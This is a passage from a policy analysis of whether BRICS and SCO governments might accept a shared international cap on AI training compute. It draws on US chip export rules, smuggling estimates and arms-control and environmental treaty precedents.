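- **The Gulf states** rely heavily on American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in 2024. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.
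- **India** has attracted large American investments, including a Google plan of October 2025 to spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Chinese technology is politically sensitive there. In November 2026 the Indian company Sarvam faced a backlash for offering Chinese models on its platform, according to Business Standard.
- **Brazil and Indonesia** deal with both sides. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes how Huawei sells governments in such markets a package of data centres, chips, software, training and maintenance. A weaker chip can still appeal to a ministry if it comes with an affordable package from a supplier that already knows the national network.
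- **Russia and Iran** cannot legally buy advanced American chips at all, so they would lose little by opposing American controls.

American partnerships come with conditions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States keep building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that stop either country from overtaking it. BRICS texts oppose this kind of unequal arrangement, but Gulf governments have still sought such partnerships because they receive chips in return.

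If Washington came to favour a cap, it could press the Emirates or India directly, and they would have to weigh their supply of American chips against a BRICS declaration. China has far fewer chips to offer them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The declarations matter more for Brazil or Indonesia, which have not committed to one supplier, than for the Gulf.

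### Developers could move to countries outside an agreement

The weakness of the third view is that companies can move their training beyond the reach of a cap that only the United States and China have signed. Several bloc members would be plausible hosts, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf governments are offering energy and capital to attract developers. Cottier and Bye estimate that a current-generation Nvidia chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so either of the Gulf chip allotments authorised in 2025 would equal about 87,500 H100s. That is slightly more than Horinger has, and enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks.

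Shipping has had a similar problem for decades. Shipowners register vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia, partly to avoid stricter rules at home. In response, governments inspect foreign ships that enter their ports. The United States and China could likewise bar models trained outside the agreement from their markets. This would discourage a company that wanted American or Chinese customers, but it would do little to stop one that published its model's weights, or a government that wanted a model for its own use.

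Washington could also bind its own companies wherever they build. Its chip rules of November 2026 already regulate by nationality. They cover data centres that serve subsidiaries of Chinese companies, even in third countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The same rules require licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, which suggests that American officials expect chips to leak from these countries. The first four are BRICS members or partners.

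Rules of this sort work poorly without help from the country where the chips are. American officials can require a licence for chips in Malaysia, for example, but they depend on Malaysian customs officers to inspect shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

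Satellite images can provide some of the information a host government doesn't disclose. Cottier and Bye used them to find Horinger's AI buildings and tell which were running. But their highest estimate of the number of chips was four times their lowest, and satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. To learn that, inspectors would need the host government to let them in, or at least to order the operator to hand over records.

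Moving would take time. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the shell to full operation. Existing data centres often can't be used instead, because AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space and need far more cooling. Epoch AI also thinks the war near the Gulf could slow construction and disrupt investment there. A high cap signed only by Washington and Beijing might therefore hold for a year or two, if they also dealt with the large clusters already abroad.

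After that, the hosts would have strong bargaining power. Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or New Delhi could ask for a guaranteed supply of chips, or for a role in running the inspections, before they agreed to enforce the cap. They would get better terms by bargaining together, and BRICS would give them a place to do it. The two large powers would probably have to concede less if they invited these governments to take part before the first new data centres were built.

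## Does opposition to technology restrictions extend to a shared cap?

A government can oppose export controls and still sign a shared compute cap, though debates about whether BRICS and the SCO would accept limits on compute often merge the two. With an export control, one state refuses to sell a technology to another but remains free to use as much of it as it likes. A shared cap would hold every party to the same ceiling, including the countries that make the chips. Whether the blocs' members would sign one depends on what exactly they have objected to and how soon a cap would limit them.

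### From chip sales to rented computing

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The rule covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for Chinese buyers. A year later the department dropped the link-speed test and extended the licence requirement to about forty more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and the SCO's four Central Asian members.

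In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, none of them in BRICS or the SCO, could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a ceiling on imports. According to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, the ceiling could rise if providers met security standards and reporting rules, or if their government reached an understanding with Washington. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could not buy advanced chips.

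The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect, according to Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*. The department had not formally repealed it by January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip and similar products in return for a 25% payment to the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set out the new policy of reviewing such sales case by case in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

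The latest rule, issued on 16 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls by renting chips remotely in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that could provide substantial computing power to companies from embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and Belarus. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that Brazil, Indonesia and three other countries now need licences for the chips themselves, that the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, and that the department acted without prior notice or public comment.

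Under the rule, a data centre or group of linked data centres may devote at most 12 million units of "total processing performance" to the companies concerned without further approval, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, they would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or a little under 10^25 in a year.

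The US government has written a compute cap, but only for companies from countries it distrusts. No American company faces a similar cap. The Chinese government called the controls "economic coercion", and they would be hard to describe as a shared limit.

Some of the methods would suit a shared limit, though. Data-centre operators have to find out who owns their customers, and the bureau adds up linked sites so that nobody can evade the numerical limit by splitting a cluster. But a Brazilian or Indonesian official who first encountered these reports as a condition of buying chips may doubt that they have anything to do with safety when they reappear in a draft treaty.

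### What the blocs have condemned

In their Rio declaration, the BRICS leaders condemned unilateral coercive measures "that are contrary to international law". They singled out economic sanctions and secondary sanctions, which penalise companies in third countries for dealing with the target. They repeated nearly all of this in New Delhi, according to the full Chinese text from Xinhua, but neither passage mentions chips.

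The leaders objected only to measures that are unilateral and break international law. A cap that governments negotiate and ratify meets neither condition. It is unclear whether even American chip controls meet both. China challenged them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that each country may judge its own security needs.

In climate policy, BRICS leaders already distinguish shared limits from unilateral enforcement. In New Delhi they urged all parties to the Paris Agreement to honour their commitments and do more, according to Xinhua's abridgement. They also opposed carbon border charges that conflict with international law. These charges tax imports according to the emissions from making them. If the leaders reasoned the same way about AI, they would reject chip controls but could consider a cap. The parallel is imperfect because the Paris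 Agreement lets each government choose its own target, while a compute cap would set the same limit for everyone.

The SCO leaders took a similar position on nuclear energy at Tianjin. They supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty but called unilateral restrictions on peaceful nuclear technology unacceptable, according to the declaration as quoted by Friends of Socialist China.

Enforcing a cap against outsiders, however, could conflict with the BRICS position on sanctions. Suppose the United States, China and twenty other countries adopted a cap and stopped selling chips to everyone else. For a country that had never agreed to the cap, this would closely resemble a sanction imposed without UN Security Council authorisation, and the leaders in New Delhi said they opposed such sanctions. In Rio they had gone further and stated that BRICS members "do not impose or support" unauthorised sanctions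 that break international law. The New Delhi paragraph omits that sentence, which might give members slightly more freedom to join such a coalition. The coalition could ask the Security Council to authorise the penalties, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto them.

The blocs' language on access is broader than their language on sanctions. In their AI statement, the BRICS leaders wanted to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains", and they made no exception for barriers that every country has accepted. The right to develop AI has no such exception either. A government that wanted to oppose a negotiated cap would therefore find more support in the clauses on development than in those on sanctions.

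But in New Delhi the leaders called for both wider access to AI resources and international safeguards for safety, reliability and risk mitigation, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS challenges tariff barriers, sets cooperation agenda across trade, technology and health* (2026). Xinhua's abridgement left out the safeguards. Demand for access is also common outside the blocs. At February's AI summit in New Delhi, 86 countries recognised the importance of affordable access to AI resources, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

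Members of the blocs also restrict exports. China tightened its controls on rare earths in 2025, during its trade dispute with Washington. At the September summit, Narendra Modi warned that the "weaponisation of technology and critical minerals" could hinder shared progress, according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi flags ‘weaponisation’ of technology, minerals at Brics outreach session* (2026). The United States has the most control over advanced chips and China over many critical minerals, so the complaint could apply to both. Governments that use export controls when it suits them probably object mainly to being targeted. If so, a cap that applied equally to the chip-making countries would remove much of their objection.

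### Official positions on compute thresholds

None of the governments of China, India, Brazil and Russia appears to have taken an official position on an international compute threshold.

China has come closest to taking a position on a shared cap. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed barriers created through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, but this again concerns others denying access to technology. A year later, the first version of TC260's safety framework proposed registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. The committee gave no number, and registering a system is a much lighter duty than not building it. Still, Chinese officials evidently accept that compute can help regulators decide which systems need attention. However, the foreign ministry has dismissed proposals to slow frontier development,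 and a cap low enough to matter would slow it.

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 grades systems mainly by how people use them. Neither requires anyone to count FLOP. The Geopolitechs translation of the SCO leaders' statement on AI opens by listing nine of the organisation's ten members and omits India, so the statement may not represent India's view.

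The lack of official positions is weak evidence of how these governments would vote, because no one has yet asked them to accept or reject a specific numerical cap.

### Why the ceiling would have to fall

Estimates of training compute, like the one for Falcon 180B, count six operations per parameter per token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four determine how the parameters should change. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimates count only these "active" parameters.

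Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer would need about 5,300 H100s for 100 days, in a cluster costing roughly $420 million. Few companies in BRICS or SCO countries other than China could afford that today. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would still allow the run, which would use less than a fifth of that amount.

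But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer could then reach today's level of capability next year with a sixth of the compute. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to divide the cap by six every year:

| Years after the cap begins | Cap, in FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Rough cost of the cluster | Runs that would now exceed it |
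|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | $2.3 billion | None of the examples below |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,900 | $390 million | The model with 100 billion active parameters |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 820 | $65 million | DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) and Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates, 2023) |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 | $11 million | Llama 2 70B (United States, 2023) |

The model in the example would be legal for just over eleven months. After two years, a cluster about a hundredth the size of Huawei's Horinger site could exceed the cap. The cap would at first affect a handful of giant companies, but it would soon apply to national laboratories and well-funded universities, including many in developing countries.

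These laboratories would still be allowed to build models up to the original capability level, because by the second year 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP would achieve what 10^26 FLOP achieves today. But many more of them could reach that level, and they would have to stop there. Governments that signed a treaty about American and Chinese companies might find two years later that it restricted their own.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the cap would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and the example model would stay legal for about nineteen months. Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. But the cap would need to fall at any plausible rate of improvement, because a fixed cap would defeat the purpose. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a developer who stayed under a fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP could, after two years, match a run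 that would take 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today.

The parties would also have to approve each reduction in the cap. If they decided by consensus, one government could block a reduction, and the cap would grow weaker without anyone breaking it. The Montreal Protocol instead lets its parties tighten existing cuts by a two-thirds vote, as long as majorities of both developing and developed countries agree, and the result binds all of them. Every member of BRICS and the SCO has joined the protocol, so they have all accepted this procedure at least once.

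### Limits on capability

Anthropic's recent disclosure makes the timing problem worse. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

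A cap of 10^26 would therefore have permitted most of this year's Claude models. To restrain Anthropic, regulators would have to start lower, perhaps at the level the table gives for the first or second year. The period in which the cap affected only a few of the largest developers would then be very short or never occur. Regulators would also need developers' own training records, since outsiders have guessed wrong.

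Kaplan's figures also weaken the claim that an equal cap is equal in practice. A company with better training methods gets more capability from 10^26 FLOP than its competitors do. Under a cap, a laboratory in India or Brazil could not make up for weaker methods by using more compute, while the American leaders would keep the benefit of their own methods. Chinese negotiators would presumably notice that the cap would reduce the American advantage in chips but protect any advantage in algorithms.

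Regulators could limit capability directly instead. For example, they could ban the release of any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, however little compute went into it. They would not have to lower this limit every year, and it would treat efficient and inefficient developers alike. It would also fit better than a chip count with the safeguards on safety and reliability that the BRICS leaders requested in New Delhi.

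The drawback is that inspectors can count chips before a training run begins, but can measure a model's capability only during or after the run, when the developer already has something worth stealing. Test results also depend on the tester's skill and tools, and most governments in the blocs have few testers.

A more practical arrangement would examine any training run above, say, 10^24 FLOP and base prohibitions on the capabilities found. The threshold could stay low without stopping ordinary research, provided the examination was inexpensive. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a register of large clusters would remain useful even if the legal limit were not based on compute.

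### Terms that members might accept

Among the designs the blocs might accept, access in return for compliance comes closest to their stated demands. A country would register its large clusters and admit inspectors in exchange for a guaranteed supply of chips, or reliable use of advanced models that a foreign company hosts. The Diffusion Rule offered its middle tier a version of this bargain, but the United States wrote the terms alone and reserved the best ones for its allies.

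The obvious objection is that Washington might not keep its side of the bargain. It withdrew the Diffusion Rule before the bargain could start, and it has loosened and tightened its rules on Chinese access within the past year. EconoTimes reported that Trump said on 20 November, without giving details, that the United States was not allowing data centres to go into other countries. A government that had opened its data centres to inspectors in the hope of getting American chips would have reason to worry that the chips would not arrive.

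A treaty could reduce that risk by naming several suppliers or by keeping a reserve of chips under international control, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency stores reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver. Suppliers would also run a risk, because a country could accept the chips and then leave the agreement. Access to hosted models is easier to withdraw, so suppliers would risk less by offering it, but recipients would find it less attractive than chips.

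Shared computing centres would give poorer members computing power they could not afford alone, and the SCO's Bishkek concept, which CADE Project reported, could be a start. If the ten SCO members built one site with 29,000 H100-equivalents, it would cost about $2.3 billion. An equal split would give each country about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, enough to train the example model twice. The operator could refuse any run above the cap.

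But sharing a site requires members to trust whoever runs it. India and Pakistan would both want assurance that the operator could not copy their data or delay their work. The site would also let ten governments together make a frontier-scale run that none of the smaller ones could make alone. And if it used American chips, the November rule would apply. Without Washington's approval, companies from China, Russia, Iran and Belarus could together use only the equivalent of about 760 H100s at the site. Huawei could supply chips instead, though it makes far fewer than Nvidia.

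An exemption for small runs would be simpler. If the treaty ignored everything below 10^25 FLOP, it would currently exempt nearly all developers in the blocs outside China, and their governments could sign without giving up much. But with sixfold annual efficiency gains, in two years 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 3.6 × 10^26 now, which is more than the original cap of 10^26 allowed. Regulators would have to lower the exemption along with the cap, and the governments that had signed because of the exemption would then have the strongest reason to object. The exemption is probably better as a way to start an agreement than as a permanent part of one.

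The parties could also apply the cap to the leading companies first. Those companies would stop at once, and others could continue until their models reached the same capability. This would put "common but differentiated responsibilities" into practice, but Washington would object that China counts itself as a developing country. Chinese models are six to nine months behind, so a one-year grace period for developing countries would let Chinese companies catch up while American companies were paused.

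The parties could avoid this by basing the order on each developer's tested capability instead of its nationality. Chinese companies near the frontier would then have to stop soon after the American ones, while a laboratory in Addis Ababa or Tashkent might have years before the limit affected it. China would lose the protection of its developing-country status, and other BRICS members would have to decide whether to defend that status or accept terms that favoured them.

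## Can sovereign equality fit unequal duties and inspections?

Nearly all the members of BRICS and the SCO have accepted treaties that give some states more rights than others or let foreign inspectors onto their territory. Sovereign equality allows this because a government that ratifies a treaty consents to its terms. When members refused such a treaty, it was usually because the inequality was permanent or a rival had not joined.

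They made most of these choices as individual states, many before either bloc existed. The treaties are therefore good evidence of what each government will accept, but weak evidence of how the blocs affect its choice.

### Who has joined which treaties

Agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons divide the members most clearly. One of these, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access to undeclared sites.

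| Members | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Additional Protocol, end of 2024 | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nuclear test ban (1996) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, South Africa, Tajikistan, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan | Joined without weapons | In force | Joined | Ratified |
| Belarus | Joined without weapons | Signed only | Joined | Ratified |
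| Brazil | Joined without weapons | None | Joined | Ratified |
| Saudi Arabia | Joined without weapons | None | Joined | Not signed |
| Iran | Joined without weapons | Signed only | Joined | Signed only |
| Egypt | Joined without weapons | None | Not signed | Signed only |
| China | Joined, may keep weapons | Own version | Joined | Signed only |
| Russia | Joined, may keep weapons | Own version | Joined | Ratification revoked |
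| India | Outside | Own version | Joined | Not signed |
| Pakistan | Outside | None | Joined | Not signed |

Eight of the seventeen countries have accepted everything in the table. Most of the eight have few data centres that an AI inspector would want to see, though the United Arab Emirates is an exception. China, India and Russia, which matter more to a cap on compute, have special terms or have stayed out.

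BRICS and SCO members are not unusually hostile to inspection. Of the thirteen without nuclear weapons, eight (62%) have the IAEA's Additional Protocol in force. The average for all states without nuclear weapons was 73% at the end of 2024, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Two more ratifications would put the blocs' members above that average.

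### Two classes of nuclear state

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including China and Russia, may keep their weapons. All other parties promise never to acquire any and open their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

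Nuclear inspections are unequal too. The United States does not have to accept full inspections or declare any of its nuclear activities, according to NTI's *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India have their own versions of the Additional Protocol, which differ considerably from the standard one. China and Russia therefore have the kind of privilege that BRICS and SCO texts criticise, and they defend it. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in May 2026, the five had even mild requests for more transparency removed from the draft, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

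India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it would have ranked India permanently below China, which first tested a weapon in 1964. Pakistan stayed out because India did. But in 2008 India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. In exchange, the governments that coordinate nuclear exports lifted their ban on selling it fuel and technology. India accepted this trade once the terms no longer classed it with the states that had given up the bomb. This is the closest precedent for offering AI chips to governments that accept inspectors.

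Brazil seems more willing to accept inspections when it helps run them. It long called the NPT unfair and joined only in 1998, but by then it had set up a joint agency with Argentina, its regional rival, through which each country inspects the other. The IAEA works alongside that agency under an agreement in force since 1994. Brazil still has no Additional Protocol, and its governments have argued that the nuclear powers should disarm before asking other countries to do more.

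In 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent. To win agreement, the nuclear powers promised a test ban and support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Thirty-one years later, the test ban is not in force and the Middle East zone does not exist. Governments that remember this will want any concessions promised in return for accepting an AI limit to be delivered in advance, or at least in stages.

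### Iran and the risks of being inspected

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA confirmed in January 2016 that Iran had taken the required steps. Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal from the deal in May 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to a timeline by ABC17 News.

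Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). In November 2026 Iran told the UN nuclear agency that it was committed to resuming inspections but could not discuss them under threat of attack. It also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect confidential material. Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill in September to leave the NPT, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) by Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

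The agency, for its part, complains that it cannot verify what has happened to Iran's stockpile of near weapons-grade uranium, and it calls this a proliferation concern. Iran had enriched that uranium far beyond what a power reactor needs.

A register of large AI clusters would help anyone planning to attack or sabotage them. Satellite images already show where the biggest sites are, so governments would have more to fear from disclosing what the sites do and who uses them. An inspectorate would need strict confidentiality rules, though these could not protect sites from physical attack.

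Iran's case also shows how much depends on who decides that a state has broken the rules. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board, which can decide by vote, found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia opposed the finding. The May 2026 review conference needed consensus and failed to reach it. Its chair said that "no one blocked" it, but that a major reason for the failure was a clause saying Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). When he then proposed a purely procedural text, China, Iran and Russia blocked it, according to Chatham House. If an AI treaty required consensus to declare a breach, its members would probably never declare one.

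### Chemical weapons: equal duties and a hard inspection rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the same weapons for everyone. Of the blocs' members, only Egypt has refused to join, citing Israel's nuclear weapons. India finished destroying its stockpile in 2009. Russia, which had about 40,000 tonnes, finished in 2017, partly funded by the United States, Germany and others.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each party hold a small amount of the most dangerous chemicals, up to one tonne in total, for research, medicine and protection. The limit is the same for Kyrgyzstan as for China.

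Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites, and any member country can demand a "challenge" inspection anywhere on another's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. China, Iran and Russia have therefore agreed that they cannot veto an inspection, alone or together. The host may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random. These rules would suit a data centre, whose owner would want to protect customers' data and the weights of unreleased models.

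However, no government demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Members will evidently sign a clause allowing these inspections, but nobody knows whether they would let inspectors in.

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention also agreed not to trade the most dangerous chemicals with states outside it. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-parties. Nearly all members of the two blocs have therefore promised at least twice to withhold goods from countries outside a treaty. This weakens the argument that their dislike of sanctions would stop them from denying chips to a country that rejects a compute cap. Their complaints about controls on chemical exports have mostly concerned the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates such controls, which India joined in 2018.

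### Time and money for developing countries

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries both funding and more time to comply. Rich countries had to stop producing and using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. A developing country qualified for the delay only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the protocol's fund, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of each group.

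The unequal duties had an end date. Companies were also already developing substitutes for CFCs, so a developing country could give up the chemicals and still have refrigerators.

Governments report their own production and use, and no international inspectorate checks their factories. But scientists can measure the gases in the air without the emitting country's permission. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, and a year later they traced roughly half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell.

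Climate negotiators gave developing countries a much broader exemption. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only industrialised countries had binding targets, so China, India and Brazil had none. Earlier that year, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty, and the United States never ratified it. Within about a decade, China's emissions had overtaken America's.

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions ratified it. The United States had produced 36% and refused to ratify, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had produced 17%. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

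The Paris Agreement of 2015 removed the sharp division. Every government sets its own target and reports its progress, under a review that must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". All the blocs' members except Iran have ratified it. In a 2025 climate text, BRICS members still tied their support to "common but differentiated responsibilities". NDTV (2026) reported that their foreign ministers asked rich countries in May 2026 for adequate finance and technology.

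The Paris Agreement won near-universal consent by leaving out common limits and intrusive checks. A compute agreement on this model would let each government set its own limit, and the countries with the most chips could set limits they would never reach. An AI treaty that exempted China as a developing country would repeat the mistake of the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted China from binding emissions targets on the same grounds.

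### Six members hold up the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions by everyone, but it can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. Although 179 states have ratified, nine of the 44 have not, and The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them. Six belong to BRICS, the SCO or both: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. The others are Israel, North Korea and the United States.

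Several of the nine are waiting for a rival to act first. Pakistan has long said it would not sign before India, and China is widely thought to be waiting for the United States. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. India objected in 1996 because the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament, and because it did not want the treaty's entry into force to depend on its own signature. China and Russia were among the governments that had insisted on making India's participation a requirement.

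The six do not speak for all their partners. In September 2026 the foreign ministers of Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan called for the treaty to enter into force as soon as possible (Government of Kazakhstan, *Joint Statement by the Ministers of Foreign Affairs of the States Parties*, 2026). All but Turkmenistan belong to the SCO.

Part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty already works, although the treaty has not entered into force. More than 300 stations monitor for nuclear explosions, and the network detected all six North Korean tests, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Governments could similarly start reporting AI incidents and registering large computing clusters before a treaty on frontier AI took effect, provided they paid for the staff.

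### Arms control in the Bishkek Declaration

At Bishkek in September 2026, SCO leaders supported several of these limits in the text that includes their short passage on AI. In the Chinese version from Xinhua, they asked parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention to implement it fully and supported the OPCW, which has inspectors. They also wanted states to abide by the Biological Weapons Convention and explore setting up an international biosecurity body, and they called for a legally binding instrument against an arms race in space.

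SCO governments uphold the NPT, as they did at Tianjin, and describe peaceful nuclear research, production and use as every state's "inalienable right". They add that nobody should impose restrictions in this field that break international law. The blocs' language on AI is closely similar, asserting a right to develop the technology and objecting to unilateral restrictions. SCO governments evidently regard such a right as compatible with a treaty that limits what states may build.

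The drafters also worded the declaration so that governments that reject the NPT could endorse it. Only "member states that are parties" to the treaty express support for it, which excludes India and Pakistan. All ten members endorsed the declaration, according to The Wire (2026). An SCO text could support an AI treaty in the same way without waiting for every member to join, though members that stayed out would not be bound.

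The leaders are less demanding about verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after ratifying it. Governments tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Since 2008, China and Russia have proposed a treaty on weapons in space that would leave verification to a later protocol. In Rio, BRICS leaders also asked for a legal instrument on space, Sputnik (2025) reported.

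Support for a broad treaty can be a reason to reject a narrow one. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. Russia argued that the text should cover all weapons in space. A government could similarly reject a red line on self-replicating AI by insisting on a treaty that covers every dangerous use.

### A limit that Central Asian states made themselves

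Uzbekistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia in 1993. Turkmenistan and the region's four SCO members signed a treaty creating it in September 2006 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out more than 450 nuclear tests.

The five have the same duties, including inspection. They promised to bring the Additional Protocol into force within eighteen months of the treaty taking effect, which the NPT does not require, and all five have done so. They therefore chose stricter checks than the great powers had demanded of them.

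In return they asked the nuclear powers for a promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. All five powers signed a protocol making this promise in 2014, and only the United States has yet to ratify it, according to the Government of Kazakhstan. Western governments had hesitated partly because an older defence pact might have let Russia bring nuclear weapons into the zone.

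The zone is encouraging evidence, but it was a relatively easy case. Kazakhstan had sent the last Soviet warheads back to Russia by 1995, and none of the five states was trying to build its own. The same governments do want data centres, so a regional limit on large training runs would be harder for them to accept. They could still agree not to host runs above a set size unless inspectors had access, which would close one way around a cap signed by Washington and Beijing.

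### How AI differs from warheads and refrigerants

Nuclear inspectors can measure how close a material is to being usable in a bomb. Iran's Bushehr power plant runs on uranium enriched to 4.5%, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, and it aims to detect a diversion of unused material within about a month. AI inspectors would have to rely on operators' records or on monitoring equipment built into the site, because a chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as it did before.

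They would also have much less time. At 40% efficiency, a site the size of Huawei's Horinger campus could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days, 10^25 in less than four days and 10^24 in under nine hours. Monthly visits might catch a breach of a 10^26 FLOP cap, but the lower caps would need almost continuous monitoring. Members already let the IAEA leave cameras and seals in nuclear plants, so they have accepted permanent monitoring in principle, but not in buildings that also process their banks' and ministries' data.

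AI is also worth far more to business than anything these treaties restricted. Chemical weapons had no civilian market. The Montreal Protocol's fund has paid out several billion dollars over more than three decades, a tiny fraction of what America's biggest technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year. A fund of similar size could not compensate a large country for giving up frontier AI, but it could pay for testers, inspectors and access to existing models, which is all that countries far from the frontier would need.

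### What members would need from each kind of limit

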